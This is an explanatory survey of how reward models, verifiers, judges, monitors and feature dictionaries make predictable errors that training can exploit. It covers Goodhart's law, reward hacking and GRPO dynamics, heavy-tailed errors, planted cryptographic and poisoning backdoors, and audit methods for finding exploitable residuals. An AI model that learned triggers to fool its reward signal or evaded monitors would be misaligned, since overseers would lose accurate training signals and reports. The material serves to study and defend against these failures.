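# Predictable errors in reward models, monitors and feature dictionaries as a warning of exploitability

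## Safety proxies, their errors and the pressure put on them

A safety proxy is a measurable stand-in for something AI developers want but cannot easily measure, such as true answers from a chatbot, generated code that does its job, or an AI agent that leaves alone files it wasn't asked to touch. Checking these properly takes a competent person time, and training a language model requires far more checks than people can do. So developers automate the checks and use them to train the model, choose among its outputs or supervise it as it works.

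Reward models, monitors and feature dictionaries all make mistakes. One argument in AI safety is that developers need to know more than the error rate, and that the mistakes to worry about are those someone could predict from the input. A model trained against one of these proxies can learn to produce the inputs that cause those mistakes.

### The kinds of proxy

| Safety proxy | What goes in and what comes out | Example | A mistake in the model's favour |
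|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and reply; a score | A network fitted to people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies | A high score for a flattering, wrong reply |
| Verifier | Finished answer; pass or fail | A program that runs unit tests on submitted code | A pass for code that works only on the tested inputs |
| Judge | Reply and grading instructions; a grade | A language model that grades essays against a rubric | A good grade for an essay with invented references |
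| Safety classifier | Prompt or reply; allow or block | A filter for requests about making weapons | No block on the same request in a simple cipher |
| Monitor | Record of an agent's actions or reasoning; alarm or none | A model that reads a coding agent's logs for sabotage | No alarm on a log that contains sabotage |
| Feature dictionary | A model's internal activations; a list of active features | A dictionary with a feature that responds to deceptive text | No such feature active during a deception |

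To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. They then ask annotators to compare two replies to the same prompt, and fit the network so that the difference between the two scores, r₁ − r₂, predicts the choice (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the standard model, the probability that people prefer the first reply is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten to every score does not change it.

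Verifiers check responses without needing a model of human preferences. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes answer checkers, which extract a final answer and compare it with a reference, from checkers that execute the response, for instance by running a program against tests or checking a proof in the proof assistant Lean. Training on such signals is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no answer key exists, developers often use an AI judge, and the training signal then takes on the judge's blind spots (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026).

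Feature dictionaries differ from the other entries in the table because they describe a model's internals and don't grade anything. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations (the numbers passing between its layers) as a sum of a few learned features. A feature dictionary becomes a safety proxy when someone relies on its features to tell what the model is doing.

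### Residuals, acceptances and rejections

Write x for a prompt together with the model's output. The residual of a proxy on x is

e(x) = (the proxy's output on x) − (the true value of x).

When a proxy only passes or fails things, its verdict and the correct verdict can each be scored as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The residual is the proxy's score minus the correct score. It is 0 when the proxy is right, +1 for a false acceptance, where the proxy passes something it should fail, and −1 for a false rejection, where it fails something it should pass. A reward model gives graded scores, so its residual varies in size, and a large positive residual means that a reply scores much higher than it deserves. Some papers use the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" as true value minus proxy, and Liu and colleagues define their error term the same way, so overrated outputs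 have negative errors in both surveys.

The words "positive" and "negative" are more confusing because they can have opposite meanings in different papers. In papers on verifiers, a positive is a pass, so a wrong answer that earns the reward is a false positive. In papers on monitors and safety classifiers, a positive is normally an alarm, so an attack that goes undetected is a false negative. Both errors are false acceptances. A reader who applies the verifier meaning to a paper on monitors will mistake false alarms for missed attacks.

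Measuring a residual requires a trusted label, which is the true value or the best available judgment of it. Such a label, for example from an expert who reads the whole proof, costs more than the proxy does. Somebody must also decide what the true value refers to. *Checking the Checkers* notes that if the standard is valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false acceptance. Watching the training run does not generally remove the need for trusted labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and shows that what developers observe during RLVR is not generally enough to detect the errors that the verifier is accepting.

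Suppose a verifier for mathematics problems passes 10% of wrong answers. It might pass them at random, or it might pass exactly those that list several candidate numbers, one of them right. The error rate is the same in both cases. An error is random if, given the true value, it does not depend on the input or the output and is drawn afresh at each evaluation. It is predictable if some function of the input forecasts the residual on unseen data better than chance. If one function fails to do so, a better one might still succeed. When the verifier passes answers that list candidates, the list is the trigger, meaning the property of an output that causes the error, and any model that can write a list can produce it.

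### How optimization presses on a proxy

The policy is the model that developers train or select against a proxy. The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Developers draw n answers to a prompt, score them with the proxy and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy writes a particular answer once in a thousand attempts, and the proxy greatly overrates it. That answer will hardly ever appear when n = 4, but it will almost certainly appear when n = 10,000, and its inflated score will then get it selected.

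Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates answers, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The updated policy then generates the next batch, and the cycle repeats. Unlike under best-of-n, gains accumulate, because a trick that has become slightly more common appears more often in the next batch, where the algorithm can reinforce it again.

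Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of the policy's own answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, say eight, and the proxy scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines whether training pushes each answer's probability up or down, and how strongly. If a verifier passes two of the eight answers, scoring them 1 and the rest 0, the mean is 0.25, so before any division the passing answers get +0.75 each and the failing ones get −0.25. If one of the two passes is a false acceptance, it also gets +0.75. When all eight pass or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

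Most developers who train on a reward model add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part, and they maximize

expected score − τ × KL(policy, starting model),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/τ). An answer that outscores another by τ therefore gains on it by a factor of about 2.7, whatever the reason for the higher score. The penalty slows the climb of rare answers. It slows good ones and overrated ones alike.

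### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s, expresses the general worry about this kind of pressure. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI researchers call it reward hacking when a policy's score rises through the proxy's errors while true quality stalls or falls.

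Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labelers and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants, so it peaked at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more gently. In reinforcement learning, penalizing KL divergence gave no benefit beyond that of stopping training early, though they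 warned that this result could depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also considered a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise. With normally distributed scores and well-behaved noise, optimization partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. The gold score did fall in their experiments, and they attributed most of that fall to policies moving to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

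A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons guarantees little because it is measured on a fixed set of outputs (the audit distribution), while optimization moves the policy toward whatever outputs score well (the policy-induced distribution). More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. By that formula, when data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

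### Yudkowsky's item 20 and the label-noise objection

The specific concern about predictable errors owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who in 2022 published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 20 of the edition that MIRI hosts, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings therefore also predicts their mistakes. It gives high scores to cases that fool people, and a system that maximizes those scores will search for such cases. Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximizing what human operators reward would kill them. In item 27, he argues that optimizing against a monitor that detects unaligned thoughts partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He argues both points from principle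 and cites no experiments.

Some experiments seem to point the other way, and readers of the list on AI safety forums quickly raised them. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered correct ones. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one and still got test accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for each clean one. In a further experiment with 20 noisy labels per clean one, they skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes, and performance barely changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. These results seem to suggest that some bias in human ratings would cause a small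 loss of quality rather than a catastrophe.

The result holds because, with ten digits and 20 evenly spread noisy labels per clean one, the correct digit still appears three times for every two appearances of any given wrong digit. The network only has to learn which label is most common. Something similar happens in RLVR if a verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* shows that subtracting the group's mean then removes the false-acceptance rate from the signal, leaving it scaled by one minus the sum of the two error rates. A verifier that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones would still deliver 70% of the signal, in the right direction.

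But this robustness applies to a certain kind of error. In the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, the wrong label can depend on an image's class but never on the image itself, and they say that they model careless labelling rather than an adversary. Item 20 concerns the opposite case, in which people give the wrong verdict more often than the right one on some recognizable class of inputs. A network that learns the most common label will then learn the mistake. Human errors seem to have more structure than synthetic ones. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, by Lim, Larson and Leach, reports that human mislabelling often degrades image classifiers more than artificial noise does, and that the difficult human mislabels can form tight clusters of similar images. This evidence comes from photographs, and ratings of a chatbot's answers could behave differently. It seems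 to me at least as important as the structure of the noise that the digit classifiers were tested on ordinary images, and nobody searched for the images on which they fail.

The same dispute appears in a forum dialogue by Eli Tyre and John Wentworth (2023), *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, since people would presumably lose value only in the places where it is wrong. Wentworth answers that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests the data are nearly right. He thinks an approximate reward model would do if it were approximately right everywhere, but says that in many situations human ratings are nowhere near what people want. Tyre is only partly persuaded, and suggests that a very large and varied set of examples might pin down a concept such as happiness on every dimension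 that matters. Wentworth grants that item 20 describes only what follows if a system optimizes hard for human ratings, and leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system.

In the comments, one participant cites theorems they proved with Drake Thomas. They treat the proxy as the sum of true value and error, and note that extreme selection on the proxy can still yield unlimited true value, for example when true value and error are independent and extreme values of both are sufficiently rare. Another participant objects to assuming independence, arguing that the difference between any two functions is not independent of either one, and that the error is likely to be large where the proxy is highest. Theorems cannot settle which description fits a given reward model or verifier, but experimenters can build both cases deliberately. Some have trained policies on verifiers with random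 errors and on verifiers with predictable errors to compare the results.

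## Why an optimizer can use an error that can be predicted

We can work out much of what such a comparison should find in advance. For a single prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the starting policy writes answer x. Any method of optimization makes some answers more common and others rarer. Let w(x) be the factor by which the probability of x changes, so that the optimized policy writes x with probability w(x)p(x). An answer that becomes three times as common has w = 3, and one that disappears has w = 0. Because probabilities must still add up to one, w averages 1 over the starting policy's answers.

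### Inflated scores and worse answers

The optimized policy's mean residual is the average of w(x)e(x) over the starting policy's answers. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and w averages 1. It follows that

change in mean residual = Cov(w, e).

The same step works for the true value v(x):

change in mean true value = Cov(w, v).

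The proxy's score is v + e, so the mean score changes by the sum of the two covariances. Optimization inflates scores when it favours overrated answers and does harm when it favours bad ones. Inflation and harm often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

Suppose the starting policy writes three answers equally often, with true values 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy overrates one of them by 3 points. If it overrates the best answer, the scores are 0, 1 and 5. Switching to a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer then raises the mean residual from 1 to 3 and the mean true value from 1 to 2. If the proxy overrates the worst answer, the scores are 3, 1 and 2. The mean residual again rises from 1 to 3, but the mean true value falls from 1 to 0.

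Optimization can also inflate scores without changing quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the AI judge scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Wahi also notes that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting on it does no damage.

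### What a drift penalty changes

In this notation, the exact solution for a KL penalty of strength τ (many papers write β) becomes

w(x) = exp(score(x)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(score/τ) over the starting policy's answers.

Lowering τ increases the pressure. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a standard identity for distributions of this form: as 1/τ rises, the mean of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score, taken over the current policy's answers. For the score itself that covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so the mean score cannot fall. For true value, the rate is

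Cov(v, v + e) = Var(v) + Cov(v, e).

Quality therefore improves as long as the spread in true value outweighs any tendency of the proxy to overrate worse answers. Both terms depend on what the policy currently writes. Early in training, its answers may differ mostly in quality. Later, they may all score fairly well on the proxy and differ mostly in how much it overrates them, in which case quality falls while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues observed this rise and fall, but the algebra doesn't require it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists three other patterns in true reward as selection grows stronger: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

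### Errors that vanish, errors that stay put and errors that travel

Random errors, which change with each evaluation, inflate the winning score. If sixteen answers are equally good and the proxy adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top score will on average be about 1.8 points too high. Khalaf and colleagues liken best-of-n selection to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. But if developers score the winner again, the excess disappears on average. Training can't consistently reinforce these errors either, because an answer that became slightly more common through a lucky error gets a new random error the next time, and over many evaluations its average score depends only on its true value. The noise makes training slower and less steady but doesn't favor any particular kind of answer.

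Other errors are fixed but have no pattern. For example, a verifier might compute a hash of each answer, a number that changes completely when one letter of the answer changes, and pass any wrong answer whose hash ends in 000. About one wrong answer in a thousand would pass, and it would pass every time. Best-of-n selection with a few thousand draws would probably find one, and a policy trained repeatedly on the same prompt might memorize it. But that answer wouldn't help with the next prompt, which has different passing answers, so the policy would have to search again.

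A predictable error carries over to new prompts. If a verifier passes every answer that contains a certain keyword, a policy that learns to use the keyword on one prompt can use it on all the others. Training also reinforces this behavior far more often than it would reinforce exploiting an error that occurs on only one prompt, because the keyword earns reward on thousands of prompts.

### A verifier that likes a keyword

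Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also any answer that contains a keyword. The keyword appears in 10% of the starting policy's correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, the verifier accepts 55% of all answers (the correct half, plus a tenth of the wrong half), and 91% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 2% are correct, it accepts 11.8% of all answers, and 17% of those are correct.

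Another verifier accepts every correct answer and passes wrong ones at random 10% of the time. On the starting policy's answers, it has the same acceptance rate and the same 91% and 17% figures.

Suppose developers now train the policy on each in a simple way. They keep the accepted answers, discard the rest, and retrain the policy to write answers in the same proportions as they appear among those kept. The share of correct answers starts at 2% and changes as follows.

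| Rounds of training | Verifier with random false acceptances | Verifier with the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |

Under the random verifier, a correct answer has an expected reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.1, whatever else it contains, so each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten. Under the keyword verifier, the wrong answers that survive the first round all contain the keyword, so they survive every later round too. The verifier now accepts every answer the policy produces, which leaves no training signal. The mean residual has risen from about 0.10 to 0.83. If half the answers had been correct at the start, the policy would have stopped improving at 91% correct, a much smaller loss. This is one reason the difficulty of the training prompts matters.

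Even in the worse case, the share of correct answers has risen. This must happen whenever a verifier accepts every correct answer and the weights depend only on its verdict, because no correct answer can then lose probability. Actual training algorithms don't weight answers by verdict alone. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In the simplest version of the model, an answer's logit (the number that the policy converts into a probability) grows at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's mean reward.

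For example, a policy might write one correct answer 2% of the time and one wrong answer with the keyword 9.8% of the time, and fail otherwise. Both answers earn a reward of 1, but under this equation the wrong answer's logit grows almost five times as fast, and its lead widens as it becomes more common. At first, the correct answer also becomes more common as failures decline. Once failures are rare, the equation predicts that the wrong answer will slowly displace the correct one, even though the verifier has never rejected the correct answer.

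### Errors that do no harm

Shang and colleagues mainly study the opposite case, in which a reward error makes no difference or even helps. Training generally makes an answer less likely if it scores below the policy's mean reward, so it matters little whether the proxy has misjudged how bad the answer is. Even a perfectly predictable error is also nearly harmless over a limited period of training if it affects only answers that the starting policy hardly ever writes. Shang and colleagues prove this even for exact gradients, where every possible answer contributes to each update, so the reason is not merely that training seldom samples such answers.

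The helpful errors are those that underrate mediocre answers. In one of their simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at the start, the policy first put nearly all its probability on that answer and then stalled. When the proxy wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy went straight to the best one. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

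They also found the effect in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each reply. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only replies that met both let it learn both. Both schemes tended to work when the starting rates were similar.

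These results suggest that developers should judge a reward model by its harmful errors instead of all its errors. Shang and colleagues tried this with a version of ranking accuracy that does not count a misranking if the worse replies all score below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. However, its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so knowing which errors are harmful in principle is evidently not enough to tell which reward model will train a good policy.

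### Predictable by what?

Someone who knows the hash function can predict the hashing verifier's errors perfectly, while the errors look random to everyone else. Predictability is relative to a class of predictors, and a definition from fairness research makes this precise.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, wanted to find groups of people on whom a classifier makes systematic mistakes, as when face-analysis software misjudges the gender of dark-skinned women far more often than that of light-skinned men. Let C be a class of functions that assign each input a number between −1 and 1. In the notation used here, a proxy is multiaccurate for C, to within α, if

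the average of c(x)e(x) is at most α, for every c in C,

where the average runs over the audit distribution. For example, c might be 1 on answers that contain the keyword and 0 on the rest. In the worked example with 2% correct answers, the average of c(x)e(x) is then 0.098, so the keyword verifier fails the test for any smaller α. If C also contains the negative of each function, the condition limits underrating as well. Ideally C would contain every function, but Kim and colleagues point out that meeting that standard would mean learning the true value exactly, which no small sample allows.

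The definition limits what selection can gain from errors. Suppose a selection rule multiplies the probability of each answer x by w(x), which is never more than B, and the function w/B belongs to C. Then the mean residual of the selected answers is the average of w(x)e(x), which is at most Bα. If α is zero, no such rule can gain anything from the proxy's errors on that distribution. If α is small but positive, hard selection can still raise the limit until it is too high to be useful. Best-of-n selection makes an answer at most n times as likely, so with α = 0.001 the mean residual is at most 0.01 when n = 10. When n = 1,000 the limit is 1, which a pass-or-fail verifier's residual can't exceed anyway.

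Kim, Kern and colleagues proved a statistical version of this guarantee in *Universal adaptability* (2022). A predictor built from one hospital's patients can give the right average for another hospital's patients if C contains the reweighting that turns the first population into the second. For a safety proxy, the first population is the audit distribution and the second is the policy-induced distribution.

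That proviso is demanding because an optimizer's weights depend on the proxy's score, so C has to include tests such as "answers that scored in the top 1%" as well as tests on the text. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, use a broader definition in which the tests may depend on both the input and the prediction. They find that how well a correction holds after the distribution changes depends on how well the class of tests can represent the ratio between the two distributions. Answers that never occur in the audit distribution have no weight in any of these averages, so the guarantee does not cover them.

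Measuring a proxy's overall accuracy cannot replace such tests. In simulations by Ye and Li, a random forest (a flexible predictor made of many decision trees) often had a lower average error than a simple linear model but a larger bias within particular groups. If something similar holds for reward models, replacing one with a more accurate one could give a policy more bias to exploit.

### Rare but enormous errors

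Multiaccuracy limits average errors, so a proxy can satisfy it and still make a few errors large enough to determine almost entirely what gets selected. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome then depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and with true quality no better than before.

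Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that errors above 10,000 occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces such an error once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its mean score by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02, so a drift penalty would barely increase. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that an optimizer can find them. If the enormous errors have no pattern, the optimizer would have to sample about a trillion answers to find one.

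If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the hopeful case from the forum discussion also holds under a KL penalty. True quality grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that true value is light-tailed and has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have gained a few hundredths of a point, with a KL divergence of more than 13.

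If errors were both light-tailed and independent, however, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured should not have occurred. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, since a policy that seeks large errors may bring out features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. The independence assumption is hard to weaken safely, because strong selection on a proxy can fail even when the proxy's error averages zero at every level of true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the error meets this condition but varies widely for middling answers and is exactly zero for very good and very bad ones, so the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers.

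### What holds without any assumption about structure

Some guarantees require knowing only how far the policy has moved and the standard deviation of the errors. The change in the mean residual is the covariance of w and e, so it is at most the product of their standard deviations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes in a derivation that the variance of w is the chi-squared divergence between the optimized and starting distributions. This divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when an answer becomes far more common than it was.

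Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a bound on true quality. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation r > 0 on the starting policy's outputs, then

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × Var(w))],

with both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy. Take a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores. Keeping the better-scoring half of the answers raises the mean score by 0.8 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.4. Keeping only the top 1% raises the score by 2.7, but the bound then allows true value to fall by as much as 1.9. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of true value, true value would rise by 2.4. The correlation is 0.9 in both cases, and only the structure of the errors decides where in that range the result falls.

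Laidlaw and colleagues found experimentally that good correlations break down in this way. In a traffic simulator, average speed correlated with short commutes as long as the cars drove like people. A policy trained to maximize average speed blocked the highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. They also trained a chatbot against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. Training with the usual KL penalty instead raised it to 16.8, and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.9.

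### Flaws that no efficient audit can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor cannot make C large enough to catch every exploitable error planted by a dishonest supplier. For example, suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can build in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. One construction works for any classifier, and someone without the key who can only query the original and altered versions cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. Another, for particular kinds of simple network, remains undetectable even when the auditor has the complete network and its training data.

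Whoever holds the key to these backdoors can predict the errors perfectly, but every efficient auditor will miss them. An ordinary policy can't use them either. Training against a proxy is itself an efficient procedure that queries the proxy, so if no such procedure can find an input where the backdoored and clean versions differ, training won't find one. The errors become dangerous if someone gives the key to the policy, or to a person who wants to get past the classifier.

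Proxies are easier to audit when their flaws come from bad training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels installs a trigger, then the trigger can be learned from labelled examples, and a defender with equally many can recover it by running the same procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when the key was designed to be hard to learn.

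The argument holds even without an attacker. If human raters consistently mislabel some class of answers and a reward model learns the mistake from them, an auditor with enough trusted labels can learn it too. This reasoning does not cover errors that a reward model makes on answers unlike any in its training data, since those errors did not come from the labels. The auditor also still has to find examples that trigger the error. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of such examples, and notes that in practice they come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from analysis after something has gone wrong.

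## How to test whether a proxy's errors are predictable

Anyone who has trusted labels and a proxy's verdicts for the same outputs can look for predictable errors by trying to predict them. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Sample outputs from the audit distribution and record the proxy's score or verdict on each.
2. Obtain a trusted label for each output, from people who have not seen the proxy's verdict.
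3. Compute the residual e(x) of each output, taking the trusted label as the true value.
4. Divide the outputs at random into a fitting set and a test set, keeping all the answers to one prompt in the same set.
5. Fit a predictor g to the residuals in the fitting set. It can be a regression on a few features, a decision tree or a fine-tuned language model.
6. Forecast the residuals in the test set with g and measure how good the forecasts are.
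7. Shuffle the residuals among the outputs, repeat steps 5 and 6, and do this several hundred times. If g has found a real pattern, its score on the true residuals will beat nearly all its scores on shuffled ones.

Step 4 keeps the answers to each prompt together because g could otherwise memorize which prompts the proxy gets wrong and appear to generalize.

Residuals can be predictable even when a proxy's errors are random, so a shuffle test needs a precaution. For example, a verifier might pass 10% of wrong answers and fail 20% of right ones, at random. Its mean residual would be −0.17 on easy prompts, where 90% of answers are right, and +0.07 on hard prompts, where 10% are right. A predictor that can tell hard prompts from easy ones would therefore do better on the real residuals than on shuffled ones, even though the verifier has no trigger that a policy could learn. Auditors can avoid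 this by testing right and wrong answers separately or, for graded scores, by shuffling residuals only among outputs of similar true value. An auditor worried about exploitation would start with the wrong answers, since only those can be falsely accepted.

### A worked example

Suppose the test set contains 400 wrong answers to math problems, and the verifier passed 40 of them. Some of the answers list several candidate numbers.

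| Wrong answers | Number | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a list of candidates | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| With a single candidate | 320 | 16 | 5% |
| All | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The residual is 1 for each answer that passed and 0 for the rest. Suppose g learned from the fitting set to predict a residual of 0.30 for answers with a list and 0.05 for answers without one.

Explained variance, or R², compares these forecasts with the simplest alternative, which is to forecast the mean every time:

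R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

In the example, this is 1 − 32/36, or about 0.11. Perfect forecasts would score 1, and the constant forecast would score 0. A predictor that has fitted noise can score below 0 on unseen data.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that g gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen false acceptance than to a randomly chosen wrong answer that the verifier rejected, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here 24 of the 40 false acceptances contain a list, compared with 56 of the 360 rejected answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. If we keep the forecasts and shuffle the 400 verdicts, the AUROC falls between about 0.43 and 0.57 95% of the time, so 0.72 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

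An R² of 0.11 can signal a serious weakness, since a policy that learned to put a list in every wrong answer would triple its rate of false acceptance, from 10% to 30%. Rare triggers are even easier to overlook. Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand contains a phrase that always makes the verifier accept it, and the verifier passes 10% of the others at random. Even a predictor that used the phrase would reach an R² of only 0.009 and an AUROC of 0.505, yet a policy that learned the phrase would get every wrong answer accepted. Both measures average over the audit distribution, but training can move a policy toward answers that are rare in it. It therefore makes sense to also check, on the test set, how many of the answers with the highest forecasts the proxy falsely accepted.

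### Auditors that learn the residual

Kim and colleagues' definition of multiaccuracy limits how far any test in a chosen class can correlate with the residual. They also built an algorithm that finds and removes such correlations. It takes a classifier it can query, a fairly small set of labelled examples, a simple learning algorithm to act as auditor, and a tolerance α, and returns a corrected classifier.

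1. Divide the inputs into those to which the original classifier gave a probability above one half and those to which it did not.
2. Fit the auditor to the current residuals three times, once on all inputs and once on each part. Each fit gives a function h(x).
3. Keep the h with the largest average of h(x)e(x). If that average is at most α, stop.
4. Otherwise lower the predictions where h is positive and raise them where it is negative, by multiplying each prediction by exp(−ηh(x)) and rescaling, where η is a small step size. Return to step 2 with fresh data.

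The division in step 1 helps because a classifier may have one reason for its false acceptances and quite another for its false rejections.

They tested it on a network that classified faces as male or female and was 98.4% accurate on test images from the same collection as its training data. On a second collection, the network misclassified 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men. The auditor was a linear regression on a compressed encoding of each image, without access to the person's race or sex. It was fitted to a quantity that grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. After seven rounds, the error for women had fallen to 11.3%, while the error for men had risen to 3.2%. On a third collection, chosen to balance sex and skin colour, 855 labelled faces were enough to cut the error for dark-skinned women from 39.8% to 12.5%. The functions h also helped to show what was wrong. In the first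 round, the faces with the largest values were all women, and those with the smallest were men in suits. In the second round, dark-skinned women had the largest values.

This sort of audit can overfit. If a flexible auditor reuses the same few examples in every round, it will eventually "correct" noise, which is why the algorithm requires fresh data.

The opposite failure, where a simple auditor may find nothing because it cannot represent the pattern, is more dangerous for a safety proxy. Suppose a verifier passes 20% of the wrong answers that are either long and formatted or short and plain, and rejects all other wrong answers. If all four combinations are equally common, wrong answers pass 10% of the time whether they are long or short, and whether they are formatted or plain. A linear regression on length and formatting will miss the pattern, but a two-level decision tree can find it.

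Something similar seems to happen with human preferences. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models based on ten language models, using a public dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. None reached an AUROC of 0.74 when predicting those choices from the text alone. The best reached 0.84 when they added four measurements: the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how similar it was to the prompt. The text-only models must have been making errors that these measurements help predict. Interactions between the measurements influenced the predictions, but each measurement had a weak effect on its own, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would have found little.

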